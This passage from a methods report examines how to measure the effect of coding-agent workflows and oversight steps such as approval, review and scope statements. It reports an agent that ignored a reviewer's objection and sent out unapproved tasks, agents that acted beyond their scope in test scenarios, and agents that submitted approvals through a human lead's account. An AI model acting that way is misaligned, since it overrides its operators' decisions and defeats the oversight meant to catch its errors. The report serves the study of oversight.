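| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex supplied about 94% of the requests without the label, while Copilot and Devin supplied about 84% of those with it, so the pooled figures mostly compare Codex with Copilot and Devin. This is Simpson's paradox again, with the agent as the confounder instead of task difficulty. If both groups had the same mix of agents, the 26-point deficit would become a lead of about 8 points.

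That lead isn't the effect of human involvement either. When Yu and colleagues compared requests from the same agent in the same repository, Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6, so nearly all of it came from differences between repositories, but Copilot's gap fell only from 41.2 to 36.2.

Much of Copilot's remaining gap came from unfinished work. Its unlabelled requests typically contained one commit, compared with four for labelled ones, and more than half of the unlabelled requests were drafts marked as work in progress. Adjusting for the number of commits reduced the gap to 24.4 points. Excluding single-commit requests reduced it to 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

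Only 38 of Copilot's unlabelled requests had more than one commit, though, so that last comparison could have missed an effect of 20 points. Adjusting for commits, like adjusting for message counts, can remove part of a real benefit, because a person who improves the code adds commits. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that no agent shows a clear effect of co-authorship, but their data don't show that human involvement makes no difference.

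The label is also a poor measure of involvement. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot's coding agent marks the person who gave it the task as the co-author. That person started the work but may not have read any of the code. Claude Code and Codex often name themselves as co-author, so their label may not refer to a person.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the accounts used to write each commit and add it to the branch belonged to people or bots. Maintainers merged 82.0% of the 23,200 requests where both accounts belonged to people and 47.6% of the 10,028 where both belonged to bots. This gap may mostly be another difference between products, since some commit under the developer's name and others under a bot's. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together made 23,799 requests with a merge rate of about 81%, while Copilot and Devin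 made 9,797 with a rate of about 48%. These two sets of products nearly match the human and bot groups in both size and merge rate.

Gaps of 25 points or more also appeared within individual agents that had enough data. Those gaps may arise because developers take over only the work they already consider worth merging.

### Three changes under one name

Comparing sessions from a single product removes differences between products, but the sessions may have used different versions of it. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The first was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

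| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing before one evaluation in a wider set showed a 3% drop.

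Suppose a team began requiring specifications on 13 April and compared the four weeks before that date with the four weeks after. Suppose also that the specifications had no effect, that 70% of its tasks succeeded when the product worked normally, and that each change lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points on the days it was in effect.

The first change affected 22 of the 28 days before the switch, and the bug affected 15. The average success rate for that period was therefore 70 − (37 × 6)/28, or about 62%. Only the third change affected the later period, and it lasted four days, so the average rose to about 69%. The team would have credited its specifications with a 7-point improvement that came from Anthropic's repairs.

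A control group would solve this only if it used Claude Code with the same models and settings. A team using Codex would have had no fault to recover from, and neither would a Claude Code team that had set its own reasoning effort and never left sessions idle. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day as the third change, so the new model, the worse prompt or both could have caused any shift in results that week.

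The bug could also have affected two workflows differently on the same day. If an operator took two hours to read a specification and then approved it in the same session, the agent would have lost its earlier reasoning. A workflow that started a new session for each task would usually have avoided the problem.

Most updates attract far less attention than these did. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model and the same 50 tasks. Later releases solved no more tasks overall, but average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. One update raised token use by 52% in a day without changing the success rate. Most such products update themselves or strongly encourage users to update, so a team can get a change like this without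 noticing.

The success rate also varied between releases, from 23% to 39%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this to real changes in the software because repeated runs gave similar results, but much of the variation could be noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, which gives each release's success rate a standard error of about 2.5 points. With 35 identical releases, noise alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 points between the best and worst, and the study found a difference of 16.

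### Scaffolds that suit some models

Even if every session used the same software version, a scaffold might help one model and hinder another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment. GAIA's questions test general-assistant skills such as searching the web and reading files, not software development. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times in three scaffolds. One scaffold was a simple loop, another wrote a plan before acting, and a third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

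Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, it scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. It gained more on these questions than Anthropic's two smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Because the gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, even identical scaffolds would usually produce one, so the result for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. However, a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds had the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001).

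The 28 points probably overstate what the planner and rater contributed. An API fault ended many of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures gives a gap of 14 points, and excluding them gives 28. The higher figure is right only if the excluded runs would have gone as well as the rest, but the fault came from fetching web pages and may have affected harder questions. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so, as Starace acknowledges, comparisons with it measure the tools as well as the planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their estimated benefits for Opus were similar.

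*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides better evidence for coding. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was best for every model.

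Some combinations did differ by more than chance would explain. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses' rates. Liu and Han trace this partly to responses that reached a length limit, after which Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A team that tested only one of these combinations could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

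*ANCHOR* (2026) reports even larger reversals in a test of how well coding agents respect constraints. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 27.7 points lower in the Cline scaffold than in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher. The paper doesn't test whether these differences are significant.

A company's scaffold may suit its own models best because the company can develop the two together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues consider this a possible reason Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. However, METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or for Codex with GPT-5, over METR's general-purpose scaffolds. With Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found that Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger task set, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

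None of these scaffolds included human approval, but the effect of an approval step could also depend on the model. Suppose specifications add 12 points with an older model, which often misunderstands requests, and subtract 3 with a newer one. If a team uses the older model for 80% of its tasks and the newer one for the rest, specifications add 9 points on average. If the team later uses the newer model for 80% of its tasks, the average benefit is zero. Both estimates are correct for the mix of models at the time, so researchers should state which models a claim about a workflow covers.

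### When to adjust for the model

An analyst should adjust for the model if the same developer would have used the same model for the same task under the other workflow, for example because the company chose it or because it was the newest one that month. In that case, any difference in models between the groups is a confounder. *A Few Pages of Markdown* could not rule out a difference in models between its groups.

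If the workflow determines the model, the model is part of the workflow. Suppose a structured workflow always uses an expensive model and succeeds on 75% of tasks, while unstructured sessions use a cheaper model and succeed on 65%. The whole workflow, including the model, adds 10 percentage points. If unstructured sessions with the expensive model would succeed on 72%, the workflow's steps add only 3 points, and the company could get most of the benefit by paying for the better model alone. A manager can use the 10-point difference to decide whether to adopt the whole workflow, and the 3-point difference to decide whether the extra steps are worth the developers' time.

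Estimating the 3-point figure requires unstructured sessions with the expensive model. If a log has none, there is no overlap, and any estimate depends on assumptions rather than comparisons in the data. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) illustrates the problem with 166 public runs of a coding benchmark, in which 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. The paper's statistical analysis attributed 53% of the variance in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to particular model-scaffold pairs.

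To keep only the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, Bulut then removed every model that appeared in just one scaffold and every scaffold that appeared with just one model, and repeated the process because each removal can leave another model or scaffold without a comparison. In the 35 runs that remained, the scaffold's share of the variance was 14%, but with so few runs the 95% interval was 2% to 39%.

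An analyst of workflows can do the same and limit the claim to models that appear under both workflows. If none do, the analyst can compare only the complete packages. A team can also collect the missing data by using the expensive model for some unstructured sessions. Predicting the results of those sessions from other combinations would probably be too inaccurate. When Bulut predicted success rates for untested pairs from runs that included the same model or the same scaffold, the average error was 7.4 points, more than twice the 3-point effect in the example.

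### What to record about versions

No one could have detected any of the three Claude Code changes from the model's name alone. A useful log needs several more fields, recorded with each request because the model or settings can change during a session.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, including for subagents | A new model, or a workflow that switches between models |
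| Product version | Automatic updates |
| Reasoning effort, and whether the user chose it | A changed default, as in March |
| A fingerprint of the system prompt and instruction files | A new instruction, as in April |
| Available tools, and limits on context and response length | Problems such as OpenCode's cut-off responses |
| Time of each message | Sessions idle long enough to trigger the March bug |

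The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the prompt's text, so it changes whenever the text does. It lets a team detect a new prompt without storing the prompt in every record.

Updates can also change what the log contains. One user's analysis of stored transcripts suggested that Claude was thinking much less. A member of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a setting introduced in February hides the thinking from those transcripts. So the missing text didn't prove that the model had stopped thinking, but bcherny also described two changes to defaults that would have affected how much it thought. The same post gives 3 March as the date of the lower effort setting, a day before the date in Anthropic's later account. Logging the effort setting would show when it changed for each user.

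Some changes on the provider's servers may not alter any recorded field. A team can look for these by running the same tasks every week with the same settings, but a small set of tasks will reveal only serious faults. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

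A team that records versions may still have too few sessions to compare within each one. Even Liu and Han, who controlled their software carefully, used several releases of Claude Code. A team whose agent updates every few days can instead compare structured and unstructured sessions from the same week that used the same model and settings. Both groups will have had nearly the same updates, although an update can still affect one workflow more than the other, as the bug in idle sessions could have.

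## What would show that an oversight step works?

A team can measure a workflow's speed on every task. An oversight step, such as an approval or a review, is harder to judge because it exists to prevent failures, and most tasks would have had no serious failure without it. Checking also changes how many failures the team knows about.

### Looking harder finds more

Suppose two workflows each produce 40 defects in 1,000 tasks. One has a reviewer that finds and fixes 30 of them, and users later report 3 of the remaining 10. The other has no reviewer, and users report 12 of the 40. The first log contains 33 defects and the second contains 12, so review looks harmful even though it kept 30 defects from users. Comparing only the defects caught before release, 30 against none, can't show that review works, because the log would contain the same 30 findings if they were all false alarms.

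Epidemiologists call this detection bias, and it can be large. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reviews studies of patients with serious head injuries. Doctors found blood clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested only on suspicion, in 15.1% of a group given one scheduled scan, and in 20.7% of a group scanned twice a week. These were different groups, so their true clot rates may also have differed, but the review considers the amount of scanning a major cause of the gap.

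Checking can also reduce the true number of failures. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, reports that recorded infection rates rise with the quality of the audit, and that surveillance may reduce infections by giving surgeons feedback. A hospital's recorded rate could therefore rise while fewer of its patients were getting infections. To avoid this problem, somebody has to look for failures equally hard under every workflow, using a method that doesn't depend on the workflow's own checks.

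### What a gated workflow recorded

The strict workflow that Abdo and Brom ran on nine features left unusually detailed records. Eleven of 247 checks flagged undeclared file changes. Six of these involved a cloud-storage program altering files in the background, three involved changes the main agent made outside any task, mostly because the authors had asked for them, and one involved a command that rebuilt some files. Only the remaining one involved the agent that carried out the tasks.

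The limits on files may have kept that agent from straying. It may also have had no tendency to stray, or the checks may have missed some of its changes. Abdo and Brom did find other undeclared changes in checks that the main agent had recorded as clean. The records can't separate these explanations because they include no similar features built without the limits.

The reviewer agent's records have the same problem. Its 111 reports contain 75 blocking findings, meaning defects that the main agent must fix before the operator sees the document. For 15 of the 20 documents, the first review included at least one. But nobody independently established which findings were real defects or how many the reviewer missed. Only five reports contained no findings, although the reviewer's instructions describe that as the usual result, so either the documents were poor or the reviewer objected too readily.

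A correct finding doesn't prevent anything if the agent ignores it. In one project, the reviewer objected that nobody had approved four new tasks. The main agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the authors, who later ordered it to reverse the result. Abdo and Brom conclude that their results describe "what the checks recorded, not what the controls prevented".

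### Removing a statement of scope

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, every task ended with a paragraph that limited the agent to certain files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar paragraph by removing it. Each of its 76 scenarios gave Claude Code a harmless request and an opportunity to do too much. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords. Software logged the agent's actions and compared the files before and after in the same way whether or not the prompt stated the scope, so detection bias can't explain the result.

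The rise from zero to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 came from changes in 13 scenarios. If the paragraph made no difference, all 13 changes would go in the same direction only about once in 4,000 experiments. The rate also rose with two other models, from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

This is good evidence that a statement of scope can change what an agent does, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues chose the pilot scenarios by hand. In their main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the distractions, GLM-4.6 went out of scope 14.4% of the time with no statement. The rate was about 2.6 percentage points lower with an explicit statement, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pilot results were also unstable: one rate without a statement was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another.

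*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents (2026)* tested scope statements, which define what an agent is authorized to do, on models that decide whether to allow the agent's actions. Each model allowed fewer out-of-scope actions when it had a scope statement. However, the researchers derived the statements from the correct answers, so they were complete. An operator who writes a statement quickly may leave something out, for example because they don't know that a folder contains passwords.

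Qu and colleagues also compared whole products, both running Sonnet 4.6. The agent went out of scope in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code with permission checks turned off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Asking may well have helped, but the products differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the result of removing a single paragraph.

### Safety roles in teams of agents

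In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested oversight in teams made up entirely of agents. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping to a budget that made this impossible. The researchers randomly assigned team structures and ran each one about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They scored each program by the share of sepsis cases it caught among 100 patient records that the agents hadn't seen, so a team couldn't change its score just by reporting more problems.

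Teams often produced less safe programs than single agents, although the gap ranged from about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 to 59 points with Mythos Preview. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to fix any file, worked better. Averaged across the models, the share of cases caught was 26 points higher than with the ordinary team, and 32 points higher when the team had both a safety lead and a written safety document.

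The combination is better supported than the lead alone. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the combination raised the safety score by 8.5 points, while the lead alone raised it by 1.5, which was not significant. The safety and budget goals conflicted by design, so these gains involved a trade-off. For example, a program can catch more sepsis by treating more people. The experiment therefore shows that a safety lead moves a team's choice towards safety, not that it helps the team make better software at the same cost.

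Srinivasan and colleagues then used a model to label whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task. As the paper acknowledges, random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the total benefit but not of this share, because the study did not assign the behaviours. The labelling model also had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels.

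Logs can be misleading. In this analysis, for example, runs in which an agent noticed harm scored 18 points lower than runs with the same testing and fixing in which no agent did. This is probably because agents notice more harm when there is more of it, not because noticing harm makes a program more dangerous.

### Asking people to approve

Neither experiment tested whether a person would stop a bad action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In an unsafe request, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user had said not to share.

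| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Extra information seems to have helped a good deal. The evidence that organising it differently helped is weaker, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−19.7 to +3.8).

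In real work, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are likely to be unsafe. Suppose 10 in 1,000 are. At the rates in the table, people shown the short description would refuse four or five unsafe requests and 82 harmless ones. People shown the best display would refuse about eight unsafe requests and 140 harmless ones. People who almost never see an unsafe request may also stop reading, so the true catch rate could be lower. A company therefore needs to test approval on its ordinary work.

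### A trial of approval and review

A hypothetical company with 60 developers is considering two oversight steps. In the approval step, the operator must approve the agent's plan and any command that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. In the review step, a second agent with read-only access examines the finished code before anyone merges it.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All coding tasks for agents, registered before the first request |
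| Assignment | Each task goes at random to approval, review, both or neither |
| Strata | The four options are balanced for each operator and task size |
| Model | The same version and settings throughout |
| Failure | A serious defect or an out-of-scope action, found by an assessor after 30 days |
| Assessors | People outside the workflow who don't know the assignment |
| Main analysis | By assigned option, whether or not the operator followed it |
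| Other results | Tasks completed, operator time, delay, cost and false alarms |

Assigning each task to a group before work begins means that early failures are counted in the right group. If the provider withdraws the model version halfway through the study, the change will affect all four groups at about the same time.

The trial separates approval from review because people can do one carefully and not the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

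Testing all four combinations, known as a factorial design, also shows whether the steps do the same job. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance (2026)* describes a test with 65 planted defects. Automatic checks and a reviewer agent together stopped 64 of them. When the researchers switched off either of two automatic checks, the reviewer caught everything that check had stopped. Removing one part at a time therefore makes each of those two checks look unnecessary. But when the researchers switched off the reviewer, the automatic checks still stopped 19 defects and let 46 through.

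Suppose the true failure rates in the company's trial are as follows.

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Approval | 3.0% | 1.5% |

With equal numbers of tasks in each cell, review lowers the average failure rate from 4% to 2%, and approval lowers it from 3.75% to 2.25%. Every task contributes to both estimates, so the company doesn't need a separate trial for each step.

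### Finding failures fairly

The assessors should see the finished code and a record of what the agent did, but no specifications, approvals or review comments. They should spend the same time on each task, then guess which option it had. If they guess much better than chance, they weren't fully blind. At 30 minutes a task and $50 an hour, assessing 2,280 tasks would cost $57,000. That is expensive, but counting only the failures that happen to surface would bring back detection bias.

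Assessors will miss some failures too. The company can estimate how many by planting known defects in copies of some changes from all four groups before the assessors see them. If the assessors find 70% of the defects in every group, true failure rates of 4% and 2% will appear as 2.8% and 1.4%. The relative reduction is still correct, but the trial needs about 44% more tasks to detect it. If they find a smaller share of the defects in reviewed code, perhaps because its longer documentation hides them, the comparison is biased.

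Planted defects can also test the oversight steps directly. The company should put them in separate practice changes, because frequent fake problems in live work would make operators more watchful than usual. It should also include clean changes, to see how often the reviewer rejects them. The reviewer in the astrophysics pipeline rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, though most of its objections identified real weaknesses. Eleven of the planted defects were errors that the reviewer had already objected to in earlier work, so its catch rate may be lower on new errors.

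Nobody being tested should be able to find the list of planted defects. *CrossAudit (2026)* describes a trial with 43 planted defects in which blinding failed because of a mistake in a settings file. Anyone could also have reconstructed the list from the public program that generated the defects.

### Approvals that nobody may have read

The company should record whether operators follow each step, but a logged approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the request. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined a financial software start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 merges that met this rule, 71 relied entirely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead, and Manji, who was the lead, had kept no record of which ones reflected a human decision. Agents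 in the trial should therefore have their own accounts, and the log should show how long each operator looked at a request.

The intention-to-treat analysis should include approvals that operators gave without reading. Suppose approval lowers the failure rate from 4% to 2% when operators read the request, but has no effect on the 40% of tasks where they approve without reading. The overall rate then falls only to 2.8%, and detecting that drop takes about three times as many tasks as detecting a drop to 2%.

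A workflow that blocks every task would have no failures, so the number of completed tasks matters as much as the failure rate. So does the time oversight takes. If an oversight step lowers the failure rate from 4% to 2%, it prevents one failure in every 50 tasks. If the step takes an operator six minutes per task, operators spend five hours for each failure prevented. That is a reasonable amount of time to prevent a deleted database, but too much to prevent a misplaced button.

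### How many tasks it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The number rises quickly as failures become rarer, even if oversight always prevents half of them.

| Failure rate without the step | Failure rate with it | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|---|
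| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,060 |

The factorial trial has 2,280 tasks, 1,140 with review and 1,140 without, so each of the four options gets 570. If the 60 developers each supply three tasks a week, the trial takes about 13 weeks. It has an 80% chance of detecting the effect of review but only about a 56% chance of detecting the smaller effect of approval. For a company that already requires approval and wants to know whether to add review, only half of the tasks are relevant, and the trial has about a 40% chance of detecting the difference between 3.0% and 1.5%.

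Assigning whole operators instead of individual tasks nearly doubles the number of tasks needed. If each operator supplies 20 tasks and the correlation between one operator's outcomes (the intraclass correlation) is 0.05, each group needs 1,140 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 2,220 tasks. That is about 111 operators in each group, so this company would be too small.

A long run without failures proves less than people tend to expect. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tasks. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tasks without a failure is about 3/n. This limit assumes that tasks are independent and that someone would have noticed every failure. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims that an AI review system made about code, but did not treat the limit as valid because neither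 assumption held.

### What a small team can learn

A team that gives its agents 50 tasks a month would need almost four years to complete the company's trial. It can find out much sooner whether a reviewer catches planted defects, because it doesn't have to wait for failures to happen. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents (2026)* describes a test with 12 small programming tasks, each in a clean version and a defective one. An AI auditor found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. Checking that the examples were sound took a person about an hour. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 55% to 95%, which rules out a useless auditor but doesn't show that this one is excellent.

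A small team should test more defects rather than repeat more runs on the same ones. Kwon compared two ways of running AI code review, using each three times on each of eight cases. One found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and the other in 14, a difference that looks significant (p = 0.017) if all the runs are independent. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units of analysis, p rose to 0.0625. A team that tests each case under both methods needs at least six cases where the results differ, all favouring the same method, to reach the usual significance threshold.

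Even a large difference can be inconclusive when it comes from only a few flaws. *Steerability via constraints* reports that a small reviewer model found 54.5% of 11 planted security flaws in an ordinary codebase and 90.9% when the code followed strict conventions and the reviewer had a documentation tool. Those percentages correspond to 6 and 10 flaws. If each flaw had one trial in each condition, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

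A small test can show that an oversight step is failing more easily than it can show that the step works. Suppose a team mixes 20 practice requests that operators should refuse into ordinary work, with safeguards to prevent any damage, and the operators approve 12. The 95% interval for the approval rate is roughly 39% to 78%, so the step is clearly letting many bad requests through. The team can change what the approval prompt shows and try 20 new requests the next month. If operators refuse all 20 in a test, the team learns less, because real problems may be harder to recognise than the ones it invented.

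The same team can measure the burden of oversight accurately, because it can record on every task how long operators waited, how much they read and how many harmless actions they refused. If approval adds an hour to each task and operators still approve most of the bad requests, the team has good reason to drop or redesign the approval step, even without knowing the true failure rate.
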